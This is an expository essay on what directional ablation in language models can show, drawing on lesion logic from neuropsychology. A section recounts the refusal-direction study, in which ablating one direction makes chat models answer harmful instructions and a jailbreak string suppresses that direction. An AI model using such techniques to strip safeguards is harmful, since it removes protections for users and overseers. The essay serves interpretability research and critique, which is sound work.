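# What directional ablations in language models can and cannot show about functional organization

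## Directions, ablation and the lesion method

Directional ablation is a technique for studying how a language model works internally. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. Researchers choose one direction in the space of these numbers, delete the activations' component along it, and compare the model's behavior with and without the deletion. The deletion is exact and reversible, and the same model serves as its own control.

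Researchers usually ablate directions to learn about a model's functional organization, meaning which internal mechanisms it has, which abilities each one serves, and which abilities share a mechanism. Neurologists have asked the same questions about the brain since the nineteenth century, and for most of that time their best evidence came from injuries. The two approaches are similar enough that ablation research has borrowed the terms "lesion", "deficit" and "dissociation" from neurology. Whether it can also borrow neurology's inferences depends on what an ablation removes, so this section first explains how ablation works.

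### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel and carry information between token positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

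Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. At any token position, then, the vector after layer L is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the attention and MLP contributions at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, which picks up some directions and ignores others, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

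Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that acts on it to match, the model would behave as before, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean something. If the stream has units of meaning, they may lie along any direction, where a direction is a vector of length one.

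### Why a concept might be a direction

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found a rough arithmetic in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For example, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". If that pattern held generally, adding one fixed vector would turn any male word into its female counterpart. But the pattern was inconsistent. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

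The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version, that every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, is false as stated, because some concepts have another shape. Several language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept doesn't rule out the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name its model, layer, concept and set of inputs. They use a small model trained on records of the board game Othello to show how much the direction researchers find depends on the contrast they choose. The model seemed to encode the board poorly when researchers looked for a direction separating black stones from white ones, with accuracies of 62 to 75%. Accuracy rose to 99% when they looked for one separating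 "my stone" from "your stone".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the hypothesis that models encode far more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be orthogonal. At least some overlap slightly, so deleting one also removes a small part of the others it overlaps with.

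Researchers want to know whether a model uses a concept, as well as whether its activations contain it. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, can show that the property is present but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and testing for use requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Amnesic Probing*: remove a property such as part of speech from the activations and see whether the model's word predictions get worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full argument in four steps: the model must contain the property; it must perform worse without it; it must perform worse than after the removal of an equal amount of random information; and restoring the property must bring performance close to its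 original level. Many later studies carry out only the first two steps.

### Removing one direction

Directional ablation, the simplest version of this, removes only one direction. To find that direction, researchers often run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference-in-means vector r. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, the difference-in-means direction.

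Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the activations averaged (5, 5) on one set of prompts and (2, 1) on the other. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Directional ablation replaces every activation x with

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the extent of x along r̂. For (5, 5), it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Seven times r̂ is (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting that from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For (2, 1), the extent is 2, and subtracting (1.2, 1.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages always end up at the same point because they differed only along r̂.

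The small example already shows some problems with directional ablation. The ablation also changed the contrasting prompts, reducing their average component along r̂ from 2 to 0, a value that neither set had on average. The first coordinate of the first average fell from 5 to 0.8, although the ablation did not target it, so any layer that reads that coordinate now receives a different number. Ablation leaves only the components at right angles to r̂ unchanged. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are nearly at right angles, so ablating one has little effect on the other. A model's directions for related concepts may overlap more. Ablation makes the averages of the two sets of prompts equal, but the sets may still differ in their spread or in a more complicated pattern.

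If researchers subtracted the component at only one layer, the next layer could write it back. They therefore usually repeat the subtraction after every addition to the stream, at every token position. In a 32-layer model, that means 64 subtractions per token, including the tokens the model generates. No layer can then receive or pass on anything along r̂. The intervention removes only one dimension out of thousands, but it does so throughout the network.

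Component ablation is closer to a physical injury than directional ablation is. Researchers disable a part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer, and so remove everything that part contributes, in any direction. Most studies that call their interventions lesions use this method. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), for instance, describes damaging groups of neurons and "experts" (subnetworks, only a few of which a model activates for each token) to try to reproduce the language disorders of stroke patients. Each component writes along many directions, and many components write along the same direction, so the two kinds of ablation remove different parts of the network's activity.

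Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of r to its activations: x' = x + αr. With α = 1, the average (2, 1) in the example becomes (5, 5), the average of the other set. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation subtracts whatever component each activation has along r̂, so an activation with none is unchanged. Researchers therefore use steering to test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, and ablation to test whether the direction is necessary for it.

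### The refusal study of 2024

Tigges and colleagues (2023) used directional ablation before it became popular. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they removed a direction for positive and negative sentiment and found that a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Developers train chat models to follow instructions but to decline harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the study that made the method popular, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked what inside the model determines whether it refuses.

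"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions, then tested the effects of ablating and adding it. On 100 harmful instructions, the intact models refused nearly every time. With the direction ablated, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. On 100 harmless instructions, the intact models typically complied, but they refused when the direction was added. With the direction added, one model asked for the benefits of yoga answered that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The researchers searched the outputs for stock refusal phrases. Because a phrase search can miss a great deal,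 they also used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer to a harmful instruction was safe.

Other researchers were impressed that ablating one dimension per model was enough to disrupt refusal in 13 models that differed in size, maker and training method, while barely changing scores on most standard tests of ability. The team also linked the direction to refusal without ablation. In one small model, a nonsensical string of characters that makes the model comply also suppressed activity along the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length left it high. The team point out that they observed this with only one string and one model.

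Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but their limitations section is much more cautious. There they call their result an existence proof and concede that the meaning of the directions "remains unclear". The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the direction, which might represent harm, danger, or something with no convenient name. This ambiguity matters because they derived the direction from harmful and harmless instructions, which differ in topic, tone and the danger they describe as well as in whether a model refuses them. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only one that does, nor capture everything about how the model represents refusal. Later studies have reported several such directions.

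Researchers have since applied this procedure to other behaviors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies it to models that back down from correct answers, and includes a useful control in which the researchers also ablated a candidate direction that had failed their validation. They reasoned that if this also changed behavior, the intervention must be disturbing the model in some generic way. *The Pain Axis* (2026) applies the procedure to expressions of distress, and makes explicit both the analogy with brain injury and one of its limits. A lesion study examines someone who had an ability and lost it, but the models in the distress study expressed no distress on neutral prompts to begin with. Removing the direction therefore could not visibly reduce distress on those prompts, and the researchers concluded only that the calm baseline had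 not changed.

### The lesion method in brain science

Researchers using the lesion method infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. In the nineteenth century, the neurologists Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke reported that injuries to particular areas of the left hemisphere disturbed particular aspects of language. The best-known case of the twentieth century is the patient H.M., who could form hardly any new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Brenda Milner and her colleagues inferred from his case that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. Researchers still use the method alongside brain scanners because it answers a different question. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, gives the example of a blackjack player whose heart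 pounds while she decides how much to bet. A scan may show that a region becomes active, but not whether the region serves the decision or the heartbeat. Researchers can find out by testing whether damage to that region impairs patients' choices, their heart-rate response, or both.

Neuropsychologists also use lesions to separate the processes behind behavior. An injury that impairs task A but spares task B is a single dissociation, which is some evidence that the tasks draw on different processes. If another patient or group shows the reverse pattern, the two results form a double dissociation, which Fellows calls a touchstone of the field since its early days. Natural injuries provide messy evidence, however. Gordon Holmes, who mapped the visual cortex from the wounds of First World War soldiers, compared the clinician to a mason building with "irregular rubble" where the physiologist has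 hewn stones. Damage from strokes and bullets does not follow anatomical boundaries. Patients also differ in education, medication and how they were before the injury. If people with frontal damage from accidents are impulsive, for example, they may have been impulsive already, which may have made accidents more likely.

### Four claims an ablation might support

Directional ablation avoids most of the practical problems with natural lesions. The experimenter chooses the lesion, can repeat it on an identical copy of the model, and can test the same model with and without it on as many prompts as needed. But the experimenter must still justify the inference from "behavior changed when we removed this" to a claim about how the intact system works. Researchers draw four different conclusions from such results, often without saying which, and each needs different evidence.

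The simplest claim made from ablations is that *a direction is necessary for a behavior*. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the model's performance that disappears under ablation, so a score that falls from 0.90 to 0.09 gives a necessity of 0.9. This number is easy to obtain but also easy to overinterpret. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with a model that stores the same fact twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). If later layers read the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the fact is still there; if they read the second, performance doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the fact was irrelevant. Results from small trained networks support this. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, a new probe fitted after the deletion read the answer with an accuracy of 0.988, compared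 with 0.987 before. On that task and a related one, deleting a single direction reduced performance by less than 5%. Deleting a large set of directions reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

Jiang worked at one layer at a time. Ablating a direction at every layer ensures that nothing can restore the deleted component, but it does not remove a second copy that lies along a different direction. A successful ablation therefore supports the modest claim that the behavior fails without r̂ when the rest of the model is left as it is, but not the more ambitious claim that the model has no other means of producing the behavior. Lesion researchers know this gap well. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a damaged region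 was ever necessary if the patient's symptoms vanish once surviving circuits adapt.

A different conclusion is that two abilities are *separable*, meaning that a model can lose one and keep the other. This conclusion is about the abilities rather than the direction, so one can establish it without knowing what the direction means. Neuropsychologists have often drawn similar conclusions about the components of memory or language from patients with diffuse damage. *From Action to Cognition* argues that this has been the main contribution of lesion studies, ahead of any map of specialized areas. The corresponding measure is specificity, which Barez and colleagues define as the effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviors tested. If ablation lowers refusal by 0.90 and two other scores by 0.05 each, specificity is 0.90. The result depends on which other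 behaviors are tested, and a researcher who tests only two that the ablation is unlikely to affect will get a misleadingly high score.

In the reverse pattern, removing r̂ changes both A and B. This can happen without a shared mechanism, and the inference that *two abilities share a mechanism* has the most rival explanations of the four. It is probably also the most tempting, because the second change is often a surprise and seems to reveal a hidden connection. A stroke that covers two neighboring regions impairs two functions that may be unrelated, and ablating a direction that overlaps with two concepts does the same in a model, as the first coordinate of the numerical example showed. The ablation may also have pushed the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, where many things go wrong together. For this reason, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats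 the effects of component ablation as a controlled stress test of the model, not as the normal function of the damaged part.

The last claim is that a function is located in a given direction, as when people say that refusal "lives" there. Brain science has a long history of the corresponding mistake. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* warns that locating a lesion is not the same as locating the lost function, since damage in one place disturbs the regions connected to it. The objection is stronger for directions, because the residual stream carries signals and computes nothing, so a direction in it cannot perform a function in the way that a piece of cortex might. At most it carries a signal that some components write and others read. Arditi and colleagues traced part of the refusal signal to particular attention heads in one small model. Ablating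 a direction can stop a behavior by interrupting such a signal, just as cutting the wire between a thermostat and a boiler stops the heating even though the wire produces no heat.

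## What a single dissociation supports

Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction impaired refusal but spared most test scores. This is a single dissociation, from which researchers usually conclude that the impaired task depends on something that the spared task does not.

Although H.M. formed hardly any lasting memories, he could still hold a few items in mind for a short time. Perhaps information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so that long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more. As Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation*, such a hierarchy would explain H.M.'s case. His case is therefore evidence that long-term memory has an extra requirement, but it doesn't show whether short-term memory has any mechanism that long-term memory doesn't need.

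Even the weak conclusion needs four premises:

1. The damage lowered performance on A by more than chance variation would.
2. Performance on B stayed the same, on a test that would have shown a loss.
3. The damage removed or weakened one thing, and the rest of the system works as it did before.
4. B makes demands on that thing similar to A's, so if B used it, B would have suffered too.

An experimenter can check the first two with enough data. The other two are assumptions about how the system is built, and neuropsychologists have argued about them for decades. Davies holds that neuropsychologists infer the best explanation of their data, as other scientists do, and that they never had a special rule of logic for getting from dissociations to separate mechanisms. On his account, how strongly a dissociation supports separate mechanisms depends on how many rival explanations the researcher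 has ruled out.

### Subtraction and locality

Anyone who draws conclusions about healthy minds from injured ones assumes that damage removes something and adds nothing. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, called this the transparency assumption, under which a patient's cognitive system is the normal one "except for a 'local' modification". Max Coltheart later called it subtractivity, by which he meant that damage can impair or delete a component or a connection between components, but cannot create one. Caramazza had already noted that if the surviving parts reorganized into a new system, we would learn about that system from a patient's errors, and very little about the normal one.

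After a stroke, patients who lose the left-hemisphere region most active in reading often show extra activity in the matching region on the right. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, argue that this doesn't refute the subtraction assumption. The right hemisphere may have taken over the same function, or it may always have had a weak reading pathway that healthy readers rarely use. Either way, the patient has not acquired a new kind of processing. Critics would have to show that the reorganized brain carries out substantially different cognitive functions, which maps of brain activity cannot show. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (2017), a study of the patient JB, directly supports the assumption for short-term memory for speech sounds, but leaves open whether it holds for word meaning or planning.

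Ablated language models satisfy the subtraction assumption better than any patient does. Ablation adds no weights, and the model learns nothing between the intact and ablated runs, so it cannot develop a new mechanism. Its existing parts may still behave differently, but a separate assumption covers that.

The locality assumption holds that undamaged parts keep working as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that it is probably false in general and described three dissociations that she thought made more sense without it. In one, patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep more of their knowledge of objects. If locality holds, the natural inference is that the brain has a component for living things. Farah's alternative was a simulated network in which some units stored how things look and others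 stored what they do or what they are for. The network relied on visual properties more for living things than for objects, so damaging only the visual units hurt its knowledge of living things more than its knowledge of objects. The damage also hurt its knowledge of what living things do, because the units that stored this were intact but had lost the support of the visual units. The network therefore showed the patients' dissociation without having a component for living things. In a reply, *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked in what sense her simulations violated locality at all.

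Locality may not hold in a transformer. Every layer after an ablation reads an altered residual stream, so even a layer with no role in refusal may compute something different, though sometimes the difference will be too small to matter. A researcher who ablates a direction and sees one behavior fail still has to establish whether the behavior needed that direction or a later component that the ablation disrupted.

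### One resource, two demands

A dissociation can mislead even when subtraction and locality both hold. Tim Shallice described the problem, now called the resource artifact, in 1988. Suppose that tasks A and B draw on the same resource, and the intact system has 100 units of it. A needs 70 units and B needs 40. If damage reduces the supply to 60, A fails and B succeeds because A needs more of the resource, but a researcher who sees only the scores could wrongly conclude that A depends on something B does not.

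Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, compare a single dissociation to walking and running. Many people can walk normally but can barely run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but works them harder, so nobody would infer that the two depend on separate systems.

Davies recounts a real example from Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. An experimenter who tested only 30% lesions would have found a clean dissociation between the two kinds of maze. Hans-Lukas Teuber raised the same worry in 1955 about damage to the temporal lobes, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. He argued that showing patients can still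 tell things apart by touch would not prove the damaged area is specifically visual, because vision might be more vulnerable than touch.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. An ablation might slightly disturb every step of reasoning, so that the chance of getting a step right falls from 99% to 95%. Accuracy on one-step questions would then fall by 4 points, which a small test could easily miss, while accuracy on problems that need 20 correct steps would fall from 82% to 36%. A researcher might report that the model has lost "multi-step reasoning" and kept "factual recall", although the ablation made each step less reliable by the same amount in both.

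One remedy is to reverse which task is harder. In the numerical example, the researcher could add an easy version of A that needs 35 units and a hard version of B that needs 65. If the tasks share a resource and 60 units remain, the model should pass the easy A and fail the hard B. If it does the opposite, a single shared resource cannot explain the result. Demand is hard to measure, though, because an intact model's scores show how hard a task is overall, but not how heavily the task relies on whatever the ablation weakened.

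### Tests that cannot show a loss

The claim that an ablation spared B also depends on the test of B. Fellows advises neuropsychologists to choose tasks on which people score neither near the top nor near the bottom. Near the top, a test has a ceiling effect. If every question needs 40 units of the resource, a system that drops from 100 units to 60 will answer as many correctly as before, so the test will miss the loss. Near the bottom, a test has a floor effect, because an ablation can't noticeably lower the score of a model that was already guessing.

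The format of a test can also hide a loss. In many multiple-choice tests, researchers count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. That probability could fall from 90% to 40% without changing the score, as long as the other options stay below 40%. Comparing the probabilities themselves, or having the model write out its answers, would reveal the change.

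The most common error is to treat a statistically nonsignificant effect as no effect. Suppose an intact model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on task B. After the ablation, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right, for a score of 74. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher writes that the ablation had no significant effect on B. Readers will take this to mean that it had no effect. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the data are reasonably compatible with no loss at all and with a loss of 13 points.

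An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. The researcher decides in advance how large a change would matter, say 3 points in either direction, and then checks whether the data rule out changes that large. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. With the 100 questions above, the interval runs from about 0 to 12, so the researcher cannot say that the ablation spared B. Suppose instead that the test has 2,500 questions. The intact model answers 2,000 correctly, and the ablated model misses 200 of those but correctly answers 190 that the intact model missed. The loss is 0.4 points and the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.7, which is good evidence that the ablation spared B. Such tests are much easier to run on language models than on patients, because researchers can easily ask a model thousands of questions and give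 the same model all of them in both conditions.

A significant loss on A and a non-significant loss on B do not establish a dissociation. Suppose the loss is 12 points on A (confidence interval 5 to 19) and 6 points on B (−1 to 13). The losses differ by 6 points, and if the two tests use separate questions, the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 16. The data are therefore compatible with equal damage to both. Because a dissociation is a claim about the difference between two losses, researchers should report the interval for that difference.

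### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested what a single dissociation reveals when measurements are nearly perfect and damage only subtracts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors, then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

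Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others, and sometimes stopped only one. These transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two bits, and no part of the chip is for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading for a neuroscientist to call a transistor a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" because disabling it stops only that game.

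The dissociations were real. Without a certain transistor, *Donkey Kong* would not start but the other two games would, so *Donkey Kong* depended on something the others did not need, at least while starting up. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the transistor's function was to run *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also doubted that the pattern would generalize to other games. If a fourth game needed the same operation, the transistor would no longer look specific to *Donkey Kong*.

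The refusal direction may be specific to refusal only among the behaviors tested, because it could have a more general role that refusal depends on and the other tests do not require.

### Language units in ten models

The same experiment is possible in language models, although nobody has their circuit diagram. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and looked for units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units. They then disabled the most language-selective 1% of units and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of units chosen at random from the rest.

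Disabling the language-selective units lowered the average score across ten models and three sets of language tests from 73 to 45, while disabling the random units lowered it only to 71. Intact models completed the phrase "The quick brown fox" in the familiar way. Mistral-7B produced "fool" over and over when its language units were disabled, but still wrote that the fox jumped over the dog when random units were disabled. Much smaller lesions sometimes had a large effect too. Disabling 46 units lowered the small model Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, although disabling 163 units lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2.

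The random condition shows that losing just any 1% of units would not have this effect. But a dissociation requires testing one lesion on two tasks, and this control tests different lesions on the same task. Performance on one of the two tasks would also have to survive the loss of the language units, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that little can. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. A language model, however, receives every task as text, so if it can no longer process sentences, it fails at all of them. The language-selective units are like the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game. They are necessary for language tasks, but the experiment can't show whether they are specific to language.

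The ablated models got much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether its sentiment is positive, but their scores changed less on two tests of inference between sentences. The team suggest that the inference tests may rely on other units. If the intact models were barely better than guessing on those two tests, a floor effect would produce the same pattern.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialized for reasoning and for social inference. To find reasoning units, they compared units' responses to 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. They disabled the 1% of units that responded most to the hard sums, then gave the models 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. They reported specialized reasoning units in only three of ten models and social-inference units in only four. The figures below are the percentages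 of these questions that five of the ten models answered correctly.

| Model | Intact | Reasoning units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The team counted the models in the first three rows as having specialized units. Phi-3.5-Mini gives the strongest evidence, since its score fell by 8 points when its reasoning units were disabled but rose slightly when random units were disabled. Disabling Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning units lowered its score by 9 points, but disabling random units lowered it just as much, so the drop doesn't show that the reasoning units are specialized. Falcon-7B scored at chance before any units were disabled, so its unchanged score is no evidence that it lacks reasoning units.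 Llama-2-13B started only about 4 points above chance, so its score had little room to fall.

The team expected a specialized reasoning network to matter more as questions got harder. Confirming that prediction would not distinguish a reasoning mechanism from a shared resource, because hard questions are also the first to fail when a general resource runs short. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablation instead lowered accuracy by 14 points on the easiest questions and by under 5 on the hardest. This result is not evidence against specialization, because the intact model answered only 32% of the hardest questions correctly, 7 points above chance, and so had little accuracy to lose. A proper test of the prediction would need a model that does well at every level of difficulty.

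The small number of positive cases is therefore hard to interpret. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that such systems may emerge in only some models or be harder to find. They tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and used one benchmark for each ability. Much stronger models now exist, and using them would make the floor effect in mathematics easy to avoid.

### A core shared by three languages

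Researchers have since looked for separate parts within language processing. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether multilingual models process English, Chinese and French with shared machinery. They trained each of six models further on novels in one language at a time. They then scored every weight (a number the model learns in training) by multiplying its size by how strongly the model's prediction error responded to changes in it. They called the weights with the highest combined score across the three languages the "core", and set the top 1% of them to zero.

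They measured how well the models' activations predicted brain activity, rather than how well the models performed a task. The brain data came from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language inside a scanner. The study compared intact models, models with random weights removed, and models without the core. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60% relative to the intact models. That figure includes whatever harm would come from removing any 1% of the weights. Only the comparison with random removal separates the core's specific effect from that general harm. But that comparison matches the lesions by number of weights and not by their size, and the scoring used to select the core favors large weights. Studies of directional ablation face a similar problem when they choose random directions as controls.

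The core lesion also severely impaired text prediction. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have done better. Activations from the lesioned model predict brain activity poorly, as expected after such severe damage, so this result reveals little about which computations the prediction needs.

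Cui and colleagues concede that general degradation may explain part of the loss. They reply that the loss was greatest in the brain's language areas, whereas indiscriminate damage should reduce prediction everywhere. But the intact models also predicted activity best in those areas, so prediction could fall further there even if the damage was indiscriminate. The team suggests two better tests. One is to remove different percentages of the weights, and the other is to compare lesions that harm the model's language performance equally but remove different weights. If two equally harmful lesions affected the prediction of brain activity differently, general degradation could not explain the difference.

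Their other lesions come closer to a dissociation. These removed weights that mattered much more for one language than for the other two, and left the models largely functional. In Mistral-8B, the model they describe in detail, removing each language's weights weakened predictions most for listeners of that language. The separation was incomplete, since the English and French lesions each weakened predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners. But if English predictions were merely more fragile than Chinese ones, every lesion should have weakened them more, and the Chinese lesion weakened the Chinese predictions more.

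## Double dissociation and its critics

In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., with nearly the reverse of H.M.'s problem. K.F. could reliably repeat back only one or two spoken digits, yet he learned and remembered new material well. H.M.'s case had left open the possibility that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. If it did, K.F. should have struggled to learn anything, so the two cases together count heavily against that hierarchy.

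Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in 1955. In his definition, which Davies quotes, one patient has a deficit on task II but not on task I, and another patient, with damage in a different place, has the reverse. Neuropsychologists who study mental processes rather than brain regions later dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places. In a language model, the pattern requires two ablations, one that lowers performance on A but not on B and another that does the opposite.

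The resource artifact cannot produce this pattern as long as having more of the resource never hurts either task. In the earlier example, A needed 70 units and B needed 40. A lesion that leaves 60 units impairs only A, but no lesion can impair only B, because any supply below 40 is also below 70. The same is true for any numbers. If lesion 1 leaves r₁ units and lesion 2 leaves r₂, a lower score on A after lesion 1 than after lesion 2 implies that r₁ < r₂. A lower score on B after lesion 2 than after lesion 1 implies that r₂ < r₁, so the two results cannot occur together.

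The argument compares the effects of two lesions on the same task, so it isn't enough for each lesion to hurt a different task more. Suppose one lesion leaves scores of 60% on A and 50% on B, and another leaves 20% on A and 30% on B. A has the higher score after the first lesion and B after the second, but the second lesion is worse for both tasks. Loss of a single resource could therefore explain all four scores, if the score on A falls more steeply than the score on B as the resource runs out.

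### What a single quantity can still explain

Lowering and raising a single quantity will produce a double dissociation if too little of it impairs one task and too much impairs another. Arditi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Ablating the refusal direction impaired refusing and largely spared answering, while adding it impaired answering and presumably spared refusing. Anyone who counted refusing and answering as two abilities would find a double dissociation between them, although the researchers had manipulated only one direction. Two ablations could produce the same pattern if damage improves performance on one of the tasks, as in what neurologists call paradoxical lesion effects.

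*What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003) opened a debate on the inference in the journal *Cortex*. In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner had worked out which results a single process cannot produce. Their framework assumes that each score either only rises or only falls as the underlying process increases. Under this assumption, a double dissociation excludes only a single process that helps both tasks. Kadlec and van Rooij, who contributed to the debate, point to a stronger pattern from the same framework, the reversed association, in which the two scores change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

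For example, suppose an intact model scores 100 on both tasks. One ablation lowers its score on A to 50 and leaves B at 100, and another lowers B to 50 and leaves A at 100. A single quantity can explain this if too little of it impairs only A, too much impairs only B, and the intact model has an amount in between. Now suppose a third ablation lowers both scores to 70. The score on A would mean the model has too little of the quantity, and the score on B would mean it has too much. No single quantity can explain all three results, so there must be at least two processes.

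This establishes only the number of processes, and one of them may be uninteresting. It could be the model's general competence, which any clumsy ablation reduces, while the other is the same quantity that was too low or too high before. To argue that A and B each have their own mechanism, researchers also need evidence that each ablation removed something the impaired task uses. They could, for example, restore what they removed and check whether performance recovers.

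Even if each task has a component of its own, the tasks may share nearly everything else. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other can't, but people don't have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. A double dissociation can also occur when neither task has a component of its own. Javelin throwing and shot-putting both use the whole hand but press on different parts of it, so a blister can ruin one and leave the other almost unaffected.

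Chater also describes a double dissociation that comes entirely from people's fallback strategies. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. The injuries separate the tasks only because people can work around a different injury in each one. Language models can also compensate for damage within a single run, so an ablation may spare a task that normally uses the ablated part.

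### Double dissociations in trained networks

Chater's examples are thought experiments, but researchers have also produced double dissociations in artificial networks whose workings they could inspect. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) starts with two patients with reading disorders. C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words correctly but did worse on concrete ones, while the other patient read concrete words better. Together, the two cases seem to suggest that the brain has separate stores for abstract and concrete words.

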